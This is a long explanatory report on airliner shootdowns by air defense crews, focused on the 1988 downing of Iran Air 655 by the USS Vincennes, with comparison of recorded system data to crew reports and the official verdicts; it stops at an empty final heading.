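# Civilian Airliners Shot Down by Air Defense Crews Expecting Attack

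## How an air defense crew decides to fire

Several times since 1988, surface-to-air missile crews have shot down a passenger airliner, apparently after mistaking it for a military aircraft or a missile. In the best-known cases, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655 over the Persian Gulf in 1988, a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and an Iranian air defense unit shot down Ukraine International PS752 minutes after it left Tehran in 2020. The three shootdowns killed 764 people, and in each a person made the decision to fire.

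People have long disagreed about whether more automation would have saved those aircraft. Some conclude that software would have held fire, because the recorded data show an airliner flying as airliners normally do. Others think software with poor data and little time would go wrong in much the same way as a hurried crew. Both positions rest on assumptions about what a crew does between the aircraft's first appearance on a screen and the launch.

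### From contact to launch

A Patriot battery, the US Army's main long-range air defense unit, is a convenient example because much about it is public. It consists of a radar, a power plant, an antenna mast, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control cabin. White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, an undated US Air Force profile of a battalion in the Gulf region, lists a cabin crew of three: a tactical control officer, an assistant and a communications specialist.

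The radar and its software handle detection and tracking. Once the radar picks up an object, the system locks on and works out its speed, altitude and trajectory (Defense News, *Patriot air defense interception is costly. Here's how it works*, 2026). The contact gets a number and becomes a track, but nobody knows yet what it is.

The crew then identifies the aircraft by giving it a label. Patriot labels have included friend, assumed friend, unknown and hostile. A developmental system for the Navy's Aegis ships used a finer scale, with "unknown" between "unknown-assume enemy" and "unknown-assume friend". Neither system had a separate label for neutral aircraft, so the label for an airliner had to be some form of friend or unknown.

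Crews judge an aircraft's intent separately from its identity. Under the Army's air defense manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), crews and their headquarters first classify and identify every track, then evaluate the threat it poses to whatever they are defending. An unidentified aircraft descending toward the airfield may be more of a threat than an enemy aircraft flying home.

If there is time, someone can warn the aircraft by radio. A warship can send the warning itself, but a missile battery on land usually depends on a headquarters or an air traffic controller to send it. The pilot may still not hear it, because military fighters mostly use UHF radio and airliners VHF. The US Office of Technology Assessment noted this mismatch in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), part of a study for Congress on friendly fire.

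A crew normally gets permission to fire from higher echelons. Lieutenant Justyne Foster, a tactical control officer, told White that these echelons tell the crew what is and is not a threat. The battery's own equipment can't determine this alone, so the battery relies on identifications sent over a data link. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* says that in a large battle with many tracks, traffic could saturate the networks of the early 1990s and delay those identifications.

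Foster put the decision to engage at "as little as 30 seconds." Public manuals give the order of the steps but hardly ever a time for each one, so her figure, a minimum, has to stand for most of the sequence. An airliner at 450 knots covers about 7 kilometers in 30 seconds, and if the radar first detects it 100 kilometers out and heading straight in, it needs about seven minutes to arrive. A ballistic missile at 1.5 kilometers a second covers 45 kilometers in the same 30 seconds. A crew therefore has far less time if the label leads it to believe it is watching a missile rather than an aircraft.

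On a warship, more people share the same work. *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, a US Navy training text, gives an invented example of a cruiser 300 nautical miles off a hostile coast at two in the morning, on an alert that means hostilities are probable. Equipment that detects radar emissions gives the first alarm and matches the signal to an attack aircraft. The search radar then finds the contact, and a second radar measures its altitude. When the aircraft's radar switches from searching to tracking a single target, the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's weapons in the captain's absence, concludes that an attack is imminent, tells the commander responsible for air defense, and authorizes the launch.

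Nobody in this story warns the aircraft or asks whether it might be an airliner, and nobody needs to, because the trainee has positive evidence of an enemy from the first minute. Real crews often lack such evidence.

### What a transponder can show

An airliner's transponder works much like a fighter's IFF (identification friend or foe) set. A radar site sends two radio pulses, and the gap between them determines the type of reply the aircraft sends: 5 microseconds for Mode II, 8 for Mode III, and 21 for altitude. The reply has twelve slots, each with or without a pulse, so there are 2^12 = 4,096 possible codes. Only military aircraft use Mode II, but military and civil aircraft both use Mode III because the military had released the format for civil use by 1953. Civil controllers call it Mode A.

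A Mode III reply therefore does little to show whether an aircraft is an airliner, since a military aircraft also sends one if its pilot has left the transponder on. A Mode II reply suggests a military aircraft, but not which country's. Any reply is useful only if the radar site matches it to the right aircraft. Because the transponder transmits in all directions, the site works out which aircraft replied from the direction its own antenna was pointing.

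Encrypted modes give much stronger evidence of identity. The military-only Mode 4 transmits a coded query, and a transponder replies only if the code is valid. Its replacement, Mode 5, adds a last query just before weapons release, which can draw a reply even from a transponder in standby. *Mark XIIA IFF*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, calls this a lethal interrogation. A valid reply to either mode is good proof that an aircraft is friendly, but no airliner can give one.

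IFF positively identifies only friends, so an aircraft that doesn't reply could be an enemy, a neutral, a friend with a broken set, or a friend who has switched it off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they had switched off their IFF on entering enemy airspace, for fear that the set would answer a stray query and reveal them. Replies can also get lost in heavy traffic, where a transponder may receive hundreds of queries a second and the replies of two aircraft can overlap.

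A crew needs other evidence to show that a track is an enemy, such as the aircraft's radar emissions, a report from a surveillance plane that watched it take off from an enemy airfield, or the faint frequency shift that spinning fan blades add to a radar echo. The frequency shift identifies the engine, so it should distinguish a fighter from a transport, but not a civil Boeing 757 from a military C-17 transport, because they use the same engine. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* reports that in exercises on test ranges, a few percent of the targets that such techniques marked as hostile were friendly.

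A false alarm rate of a few percent might be tolerable in a war for survival, but it is a much bigger problem when attackers are rare. In an invented example, a crew sees 1,000 tracks, of which 5 are real attackers. Its equipment labels all 5 as hostile, but also mislabels 3 percent of the harmless tracks. That makes about 30 false alarms, so about six of every seven aircraft labeled hostile are harmless. The share of real attackers among all tracks is called the base rate, and near a busy airport it is tiny.

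A second check makes a crew much less likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one, provided the two checks are independent. If each wrongly flags 10 percent of friendly aircraft, only 1 percent fail both. Checks are not independent when the same problem can affect both, as when battle damage silences an aircraft's transponder and changes its radar signature.

### Rules that allow the first shot

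Rules of engagement are the orders that set when a crew may or must fire. American rules don't require a crew to wait for the enemy to shoot. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a text for US military lawyers, states that a unit commander has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent", meaning the threat of imminent force. Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Personnel at any level may judge whether force is imminent from the facts they know at the time. They should try to calm the situation if time permits, but they aren't required to. Commanders can restrict how a unit pursues its mission, but they can't remove its right to defend itself.

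Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may attack its members because they belong to it, regardless of what they are doing. A crew then only has to identify an aircraft as part of that force. It does not have to assess whether the pilot intends to attack, a step that might otherwise reveal a misidentification.

The rules also cover aircraft that nobody can identify. *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), another chapter of the congressional study, contrasts two cases. An aircraft carrier is one very valuable target, so during hostilities its fighter pilots treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless they have evidence that it is friendly or at least harmless. A defense spread over a wide area has more layers behind it, and its defenders assume that an unknown aircraft might be a friend until they have evidence against it.

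An air defense crew can err by firing on a harmless aircraft and killing the people aboard (a false alarm) or by letting an attacker through (a miss). Let p be the probability that a track is an attacker, M the harm done by a miss and F the harm done by a false alarm. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M). If a ship's captain considers losing the ship nine times worse than destroying a harmless aircraft, the threshold is 10 percent. Even if the crew estimated the probability perfectly and followed this rule, in cases just above the threshold they would fire on a harmless aircraft about nine times out of ten.

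Crews don't calculate how confident they must be before firing, but a Pentagon chart in *Avoiding Fratricide* depicts a similar relationship. As a shooter's sense of danger rises, he needs less confidence to fire, and at the extreme he will fire unless he has good evidence that the target is not an enemy. Training exercises support this. Air defense gunners who had just come under mock attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, though nobody had taught them to. The crews of the shortest-range weapons, who see a jet only when it is very close, made the most identification errors.

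Commanders can also make crews less likely to fire, but this weakens the defense. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries had standing orders not to fire at aircraft. Friendly aircraft strayed into the Army's air defense areas many times, and no ground unit shot one down, but Patriot contributed essentially nothing to defense against aircraft. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the same tradeoff between attacking a dangerous enemy and sparing friends and neutrals. It expected mistaken attacks to become less common but never to disappear.

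### What the machine does and what the crew does

Every modern air defense system automates at least part of the firing process. In manual mode, a person picks the target and fires, but a computer still calculates where the missile should intercept it. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a target and a person must give the order to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

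The choice of mode depends largely on how much time the operator has. The Army's 1997 manual, *FM 44-85 Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, tells units to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode because the operator has very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile.

That instruction contains two kinds of automation, which people who argue about "automated weapons" often fail to distinguish. Software labels the track, and software starts the launch. Either step can be automated without the other. A soldier may press the button because of a label that a computer assigned, with no time or no means to check it, or a person may do all the identifying and leave the firing to the machine. An official who says that a human was in control of a launch usually means that someone pressed the button, which doesn't establish whether a person or a computer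 assigned the label.

### The record

Missiles fired from the surface have hit at least a dozen airliners since the late 1970s. There is no exact count because some crashes remain in dispute and definitions of "airliner" vary. Guerrillas with shoulder-fired missiles hit many of these aircraft, mostly in deliberate attacks, and brought down two Air Rhodesia Viscounts in 1978 and 1979 and a Sudan Airways Fokker in 1986. Larger systems, on ships or vehicles or at fixed sites, have hit at least five airliners since 1988: the three named at the start, Siberia Airlines 1812 in 2001 and Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 in 2024.

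Unlike the other cases, the Siberia Airlines shootdown resulted from failures in missile guidance and range safety rather than misidentification of the aircraft. During a Ukrainian exercise on the Black Sea coast, a crew launched a long-range S-200 missile at a target drone. Investigators concluded that the missile flew on and homed in on the airliner, a Tupolev flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk. All 78 people aboard died.

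Fighter interceptions also differ in how much danger the people deciding to fire believe they are in. In February 1973 Libyan Arab Airlines 114, lost in a sandstorm, strayed over the Israeli-occupied Sinai. Two Israeli Phantoms flew close enough for their pilots to try hand signals. When the airliner turned back toward Egypt, they took the turn for an attempt to escape and opened fire with the approval of the chief of staff. Of the 113 people aboard, 108 died. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines 007 near Sakhalin, killing 269, after Soviet air defenses had followed it on and off for about two hours as a suspected American spy plane. In both cases a pilot had the aircraft in sight and commanders on the ground took part in the decision. They feared an intruder, but none of them thought they had only seconds to live, which a missile crew expecting an attack may believe.

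The record doesn't contain enough information to calculate an error rate, which depends heavily on the choice of denominator. American fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 percent. Some analysts prefer to compare those 35 deaths with the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed, which gives a rate well under 1 percent. For airliners, the natural denominator would be the number of times a crew watched an ambiguous track, felt threatened, and correctly held fire. Those occasions rarely lead to an inquiry, and no one publishes a count of them.

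## Iran Air 655 and what the Vincennes displays showed, 1988

Iran Air 655 flew twice a week across the Persian Gulf, from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot it down seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard, 65 of them children. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced combat system, which links a long-range radar to computers and consoles and records much of their data. Investigators could therefore compare what the system had measured with what the crew remembered seeing.

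The fullest account comes from the side that fired. It is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an inquiry that Rear Admiral William Fogarty led for US Central Command. Two of his superiors attached comments: General George Crist, who headed Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes mattered. In its *Memorial* (1990), a written case submitted to the International Court of Justice, Iran complained of hundreds of deletions in the published version. A less censored copy, now public, restores many of the deleted passages.

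### Orders and warnings before the flight

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980. Both were attacking merchant ships, and the US Navy was escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Gulf. In May 1987 Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Commanders then received revised rules of engagement that stressed their authority to fire first.

The Fogarty report quotes two standing orders that affected any airliner leaving Iran. One required crews to label every track originating there "unknown assumed enemy". The other warned that the gravest threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that would behave normally until the last moment. Flying like an airliner therefore did little to clear a flight from Iran of suspicion.

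Intelligence reports also gave the crew reason to expect an attack. On June 25 Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter, and possibly three, to Bandar Abbas, where civil and military aircraft share an airfield. F-14s flew patrols from there every day through July 2. The regional command told the *Vincennes* on June 26 that the move increased the threat to allied aircraft. It was less clear whether it increased the threat to ships. Nobody had recorded an F-14 dropping bombs, and one modified to do so would have had to come within two miles of its target (all miles here are nautical). But the ship's captain, Will Rogers, believed that F-14s could carry the Maverick, a guided missile with a range of up to 13 miles. He had also been warned of some kind of unusual attack over the July 4 weekend.

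Recent experience made a military aircraft seem likely too. Between June 2 and July 2, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 were to airliners. These counts are a poor guide to how common airliners were, because they leave out the aircraft nobody challenged. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf, and 66 used the Bandar Abbas airway in the month before the shootdown.

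On the morning of July 3, Iranian gunboats had been questioning merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz, and at 0615 one group fired on a helicopter from the *Vincennes*. (Times are in UTC; Iran was three and a half hours ahead.) The *Vincennes* and a frigate, the *Elmer Montgomery*, closed in at high speed. Some of the boats turned toward them, which the Americans took as hostile intent, and at 0643 both ships opened fire. The *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight, and both ships were still firing when the airliner took off.

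### Seven minutes

Rogers commanded from the combat information center, a room of consoles and large screens. An officer beside him advised him on air threats and also had to talk by radio to the regional headquarters in Bahrain. The three others who mattered most that morning were the identification supervisor, who queried transponders; the tactical information coordinator, who passed reports about aircraft over the headsets; and the ship's air warfare coordinator, who handled the missile controls.

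Flight 655 took off at 0647. The ship's radar picked it up almost at once, 47 miles away at 900 feet, and an operator labeled it "unknown assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. At about 0648 the identification supervisor checked the airline schedule at his console. The schedule listed a 0620 departure, 27 minutes before the actual takeoff. The first radio warning went out at 0649, when the aircraft was 40 miles away.

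Most of what went wrong began in the next minute. The identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply with code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and called the aircraft a possible F-14. Another crew member tagged its symbol "F-14" on the large screens. Rogers's adviser told headquarters in Bahrain that an Iranian F-14 was inbound. Meanwhile, one of the cruiser's two guns jammed with a round in the barrel. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

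At 0651, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the adviser told headquarters in Bahrain that the ship intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned back. Headquarters, which had no usable live data of its own to check the identification, agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Around then, an officer who had watched the altitude rising jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

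The aircraft came within 20 miles of the ship at 0652. Rogers did not fire, because the Vincennes had detected no radar emissions from it. Instead, he had the crew point a fire-control radar at it. Over the next two minutes, one operator pressed the button for a missile guidance beam more than twenty times, without result, because the air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorization. The coordinator kept pressing "engage" without first selecting a weapon, despite repeated system prompts to do so.

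At 0653 the American frigate *Sides* broadcast a warning when the aircraft was about 15 miles from the *Vincennes*. Crew members on the *Vincennes* were now reporting over their headsets that it was descending and speeding up, and toward the end the tactical information coordinator was yelling.

The airliner's pilot, Mohsen Rezaian, was talking to air traffic control at the time. According to the transcripts Iran submitted, he told Bandar Abbas at 0654:00 that he was leaving 12,000 feet. Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05. At 0654:11 Rezaian signed off with "thank you, good day". The first missile left the ship eleven seconds later and hit the airliner at 0654:43, 13,500 feet up and 8 miles from the cruiser.

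The crew had 7 minutes and 5 seconds between first detecting the aircraft and the firing order. Fogarty estimated that Captain Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds from when he first heard of the threat. Crist thought Rogers made his real decision in less than a minute, as the aircraft approached the 10-mile mark.

### What the airliner could hear

The American ships warned the aircraft on 243 megahertz, the military distress channel, and on 121.5 megahertz, its civil counterpart. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, found that the ships sent seven warnings on 243 megahertz, which the Airbus had no equipment to receive, and four on 121.5 (UPI, 1988).

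Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988* lists three radio warnings on the civil channel, apparently because it leaves out the one from the *Sides*. Fogarty counted five warnings on the military channel rather than seven. On any count, the airliner could have heard four at most.

Iran Air had told its crews to monitor 121.5, and according to UPI, this crew knew of the instruction. Crowe called the failure to monitor the channel and answer "significantly negligent". Fogarty, who was more forgiving, thought the pilot probably wasn't listening, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centers. The transcripts fit that explanation. Rezaian was speaking to Bandar Abbas at 0649:18 and to Tehran from 0651:04 until about 0651:30, and the first two warnings on the civil channel went out at 0650 and 0651.

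The airliner's pilot might not have recognized his own aircraft in the warnings sent on the civilian distress channel. The first addressed an "unknown aircraft" by course, speed and map coordinates, and Fogarty concluded that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft a ship was calling. Only the warning from the *Sides*, sent less than two minutes before impact, mentioned the aircraft's transponder code. On the military channel, the *Vincennes* called it an "Iranian fighter" and an "Iranian F-14".

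The crew counted the aircraft's silence as evidence of an attack. On the military channel, silence was hardly evidence, because an Iranian fighter was not expected to answer and an airliner could not. Ships arriving in the Gulf had been briefed that on this channel "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". The civil channel was a better test, but only if the pilot was listening and understood that the message was for him.

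ICAO's investigators concluded that the US ships in the Gulf had no means of monitoring the pilot's conversations with air traffic control. Each ship had a single VHF radio, tuned to 121.5 MHz, and resetting its channels could take more than an hour. Iran argued that the Americans must have overheard the conversations, since Fogarty knew the pilot's instructions in detail and told a Senate committee that he could explain how only in closed session. His testimony suggests that some American intelligence source had the conversations, but it doesn't show that anyone aboard the *Vincennes* heard them in time.

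### What the system recorded and what the crew reported

Analysts at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, extracted the data from the ship's tapes. The table compares the data with what the crew said during the engagement, in testimony, and in the ship's written report that evening.

| Evidence | What the system recorded | What the crew reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, for the whole flight | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
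| Altitude | A steady climb to about 12,400 feet at the firing order and 13,500 at impact | Correct until about 15 miles out, then descending; 7,800 feet in the written report |
| Speed | 232 knots at 0648, rising to 385 at launch | Increasing; 445 knots in the written report |
| Course | Between 202 and 211 degrees | Veering toward the *Montgomery*; 185 degrees in the written report |
| Air corridor | Inside it, 3.35 miles west of the centerline | Off the centerline, unlike other airliners |

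The first official accounts followed the crew's version. At 0719 the *Vincennes* reported that it had shot down an F-14, and eight minutes later headquarters in Bahrain passed this on as confirmed. By 1445 headquarters was reporting a "probable F-14" and that Iran Air 655 was overdue in Dubai. In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), John Buche, then at the State Department, recalled seeing Crowe explain the mistake on television. Crowe said the plane had been bearing down on the ship and had ignored seven warnings. In August the Pentagon published Fogarty's findings, which contradicted the reported altitude, speed and transponder code.

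Two of the crew's observations were correct but gave little reason to think the aircraft was hostile. It was gaining speed, as airliners do after takeoff, but an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400, so speed couldn't distinguish one from the other. It was also off the centerline of its air corridor, but the corridor extended 10 miles to either side. The large screen in front of Rogers's adviser showed the corridor as a single line, without indicating its width.

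#### The Mode II code

Aegis automatically queried the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a minute, in several modes including Mode II. It matched the replies to numbered tracks and never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655. The F-14 report came from a separate device that let the identification supervisor send queries by hand.

The box displayed only replies from a chosen distance. A radio signal takes about 12.4 microseconds to travel one mile out and back, so a reply from the airport, 47 miles away, arrives about 580 microseconds after the query, and one from 34 miles away arrives after about 420. The operator set a window of time, called the range gate, and the box did not display replies that arrived outside it.

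When the supervisor selected the airliner on his console as it took off, the gate was over the airport. The symbol on his screen then moved with the aircraft, but the gate stayed put because on this equipment it had to be moved by hand. According to the tapes, he kept the track selected for almost 90 seconds. By then any Mode II reply on the box would have come from near the runway, though it looked on his screen as if he was querying the aircraft in flight. He could not have detected the mistake from the direction of the reply either, because the airliner was flying almost straight at the ship and at 0650 was still on the same bearing as the airport.

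A parked aircraft 47 miles away would normally be below the ship's radio horizon. That day, however, a layer of air over the sea was trapping radio signals and carrying them much farther than usual, an effect called ducting, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query. Fogarty considered this the likely source of the code, and Crist called it plausible, but nobody identified the aircraft that replied. Another possible source was an Iranian C-130 transport that took off just as the missiles launched. It was sending Mode I, code 11, which an operator might misread as Mode II, code 1100.

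The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again after the F-14 report and got only Mode III, which should have made a single stray reply easy to correct. But by then several people on the headsets believed they had also heard the ship's signals intelligence room report an F-14. The room's staff denied this. Fogarty thought the room probably had given the first alert, while Crist accepted the denial. The crew thought it had two independent sources for the F-14, but it may have had only one.

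#### The altitude

The four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used showed an aircraft's position, course, speed and whatever tag an operator had typed, but could not show its current altitude. To find the altitude, an officer had to select the track and read a number on a small display at his console. He had to remember that number and look again to learn whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

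The tactical information coordinator's display showed the aircraft climbing steadily while he was reporting a descent. Fogarty suggested that he may have confused the altitude with the range, which was falling, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested scenario fulfillment, in which someone who is sure of an attack reads contrary data as confirming it.

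Rogers's adviser had the same kind of display directly in front of him but did not check it, because he trusted the men who were reporting. Rogers did not normally use his own display because he considered his operators better at reading it, and he was mostly watching the gunboats.

Several crew members later remembered 7,800 feet as a reading from before the launch. This was probably an honest mistake, because the airliner did pass through that altitude as it fell, about 33 seconds after the missile hit.

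The figure of 445 knots may have come from another aircraft. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as number 4474. A minute later it switched to 4131, the number the *Sides* was using for the same aircraft. At 0651 a British warship, HMS *Manchester*, began using 4474 on the shared data network for a friendly attack aircraft more than 100 miles away. The tapes show that at 0652 someone on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft under that number was flying at 448 knots. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the network because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. But a person who remembered the old number could still have looked up the wrong aircraft. There is no evidence that this reading reached Rogers.

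### Two stories about the computer

Writers on automation often cite the *Vincennes*, and they have drawn opposite lessons from it. Fogarty's findings don't support either version of what happened. The defense researcher Lauren Kahn and her co-authors, writing in 2024 and 2026, present it as a case in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and people overruled it. P. W. Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), describes a crew that trusted the computer's F-14 label over the evidence in front of it.

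Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude, speed and position and recorded a Mode III code, which military aircraft also use, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to recognize types of aircraft, which was "still a matter for human judgment". The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Iran disputed these limits, pointing out that the *Vincennes* crew had correctly addressed an Iranian P-3 patrol plane as a P-3 that same morning without receiving a transponder code from it. But the crew could have recognized the P-3 in other ways, such as from its patrol pattern, and one crew member remembered seeing transponder replies from it.

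People, not the computer, labeled the aircraft an F-14. One person announced an F-14 after reading a hand-operated box, and another typed the tag. An operator following a standing order had earlier labeled it "unknown assumed enemy". Aegis could apply some labels automatically, but the automatic rule that the report describes covered only aircraft above 55,000 feet flying faster than 1,150 knots, and Flight 655 was far lower and slower.

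Kahn and her co-authors are right on one important point, that the system's data were correct and pointed away from an attack. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied on those data alone, he "might not have engaged". The "might" is justified because, even with perfect data, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft that was flying toward him from a military airfield and not answering.

Singer's version is also partly right. Once the tag was on the large screens, everyone could see "F-14" at a glance, but nothing on the screens showed that it was a human guess based on one reply. The system's altitude measurement was accurate and would have raised doubts, but it was in small figures on individual consoles. After visiting a mock-up of the control room, Crowe concluded that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. He wanted the large screens to show whether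 an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty also asked the Navy to look for a way to make the range gate follow the selected track automatically.

Fogarty also blamed a deeper mismatch between the Navy's weapons and its means of identifying targets. The Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean, and its weapons could reach farther, and often react faster, than its sensors could evaluate a target. Training had the same weakness in identification. In an exercise near the Philippines that May, the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft amid other traffic and relied mainly on encrypted transponder replies, which airliners can't send.

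### Was the captain right to fire?

Crowe defended Rogers by arguing that no single mistake had decided the outcome, though he did not claim that the crew had performed well. Without the F-14 report, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". Even without the Mode II code, it could have been an attacker, because Iranian fighters had threatened US forces in April with their transponders silent. An attacker might choose to fly in a civil corridor, and even a climbing aircraft was low enough to attack within the next 9 miles.

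Each of these points is reasonable, but considering the mistakes one at a time hides their combined effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that three false reports each triple the captain's estimate of the odds of an attack, so that together they multiply it by 27. If any one report were missing, the other two would still multiply it by 9, which might be enough for him to fire. He would hold fire if all three were missing, because nothing would have raised his estimate. The actual reports weren't independent, either, since the belief that the plane was an F-14 probably influenced how people heard everything after it.

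Crist gave the mistakes more weight. He agreed that Rogers had decided correctly on the information he had, but wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". He also faulted the adviser for not looking at his display. How much the reports of a descent mattered depends partly on when Rogers heard them, which is uncertain. Fogarty's team put the first such report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The tactical information coordinator himself remembered no change in altitude until the aircraft was 11 miles away, and according to the recorded ranges, Rogers turned the key slightly before then. Other crew members remembered hearing of a descent much earlier.

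Crowe preferred to blame six problems that Rogers could not control:

- the battle with the boats
- the takeoff from a military airfield
- the direct approach toward the ship
- the absence of any identifying emissions
- the unanswered warnings
- the lack of time

None of the six signs distinguishes a fighter from Flight 655. Every airliner leaving Bandar Abbas took off from that airfield. The *Vincennes* was one mile from the centerline of the airway, so a flight to Dubai would head almost straight for it. Fogarty's analysts thought the ship was unlikely to detect an Airbus's weather radar during a climb, and an F-14 could fly with its radar off.

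Crowe's case therefore depends more on the burden of proof than on evidence of an attack. He wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise". Under that standard, a captain may fire even when the probability of an attack is quite low.

The airline schedule might have supplied some of the missing evidence that the aircraft was civilian. Crowe stressed that it took off 27 minutes after any scheduled departure. Iran replied that the schedule lists when aircraft leave the gate, so the takeoff was only 12 to 17 minutes late. Iran also pointed out that no other civil flight was due out of Bandar Abbas that morning, and that the Americans had been tracking aircraft for hours without seeing Flight 655. A late airliner was therefore an obvious candidate for the unknown track. Iran's argument here is strong, although the officer checking the schedule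 had only moments to work this out.

#### The view from the Sides

The *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew remembered identifying it as a regular Iranian passenger flight from its transponder code and rising altitude. One of them said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. An observer described growing excitement and yelling in the control room about a commercial aircraft. The timeline includes no message from the *Sides* passing this identification to the *Vincennes*.

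David Carlson, captain of the frigate *Sides*, decided that the aircraft was no threat. Fogarty recorded his reasons: the aircraft would not pass close to his ship, it was emitting no radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had proved harmless. Most of those reasons would hold even for a real F-14, but Iran cited his decision as proof that the *Sides* had correctly identified an airliner. The *Sides* had also pointed its fire-control radar at the aircraft at 0648 and seen no reaction, which Carlson thought most unusual for an attacker. An airliner would not be expected to react, because airliners don't carry radar warning equipment.

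Carlson's judgment shows that a trained officer could look at much the same data and feel no need to fire. The comparison with the *Vincennes* crew is imperfect, because the aircraft was not flying toward the *Sides* and Carlson was not fighting the gunboats.

Carlson, who had been captain of a nearby ship, later became the best-known critic of the *Vincennes*. In the naval magazine *Proceedings* in September 1989, he wrote that the cruiser had seemed consistently aggressive in the month before the shootdown and had acquired the nickname "Robo Cruiser". He was well placed to notice this, and he guessed that its crew "hankered for an opportunity to show their stuff". Iran quoted his article to the court. Rogers did seek permission to attack the boats, and his ship did enter Iranian waters. But he let the aircraft come well inside the 20-mile line at which he had said he would fire. Fogarty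 took that delay as a sign that Rogers understood how serious the consequences would be.

#### Iran's case and the official verdicts

Iran denied that the shootdown was an accident. It called the shootdown an international crime, committed by a ship that had no right to be in Iranian waters, and argued that nobody could have misread displays as simple as those of Aegis. The recordings make a deliberate attack on a known airliner seem unlikely, because the crew was already calling the aircraft an F-14 over the radio four minutes before the firing order, when there was no shootdown to excuse. But the crew could have sincerely believed this and still been careless, and Iran's legal claims did not depend only on what the crew had believed.

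Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by any American involved, but Crist had given one officer an administrative censure. Crowe argued that the officer's performance was not culpable and that a censure letter meant to be private could not serve its purpose amid so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the censure withdrawn, according to the public version from the U.S. Department of Defense, which blacks out the officer's name.

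ICAO's council took a position between those of Iran and the United States. In December 1988 Iran asked it to condemn the shootdown and explicitly recognize it as an international crime, according to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). The council had deplored the use of weapons against a civil aircraft but did not adopt Iran's wording. Its resolution of March 1989 attributed the "accidental destruction" of the airliner to events and errors in identification. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice that May. The court never ruled on who was responsible, because the two governments settled the case in 1996.

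## Why crews see the attack they expect: research after 1988

The Navy psychiatrist and physiologist who suggested scenario fulfillment had gone to Bahrain to find out whether conditions in the *Vincennes* control room had affected what the crew perceived and passed on. They applied the idea to the tactical information coordinator, who had reported that the aircraft was descending while it was climbing.

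General Crist quoted the specialists' reasoning in his comments on the U.S. Department of Defense report. The coordinator was certain that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 heading for the ship and ignoring warnings. When someone is that certain, the specialists wrote, "the mind may reject incongruent data" or misperceive it, which keeps the story consistent. The coordinator would have expected an attacking fighter to lose altitude, and he reported that the aircraft was losing altitude.

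The specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and they were explaining a single event that nobody could repeat. Fogarty's simpler suggestion, that the man confused altitude with range, would explain the same reports. Both explanations could be true, since someone expecting a dive would be less likely to notice that the falling number was the range.

Laboratory research makes the general idea plausible. *Predecisional Information Distortion and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Early Preferences in Choice* (DeKay, 2015) describes a very common bias in which people who begin to favor one option tend to evaluate later information in its favor. This research is about choosing between options, so it is only a parallel to reading a radar display, but it suggests that an operator could distort evidence without being frightened or exhausted.

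### What psychologists told Congress

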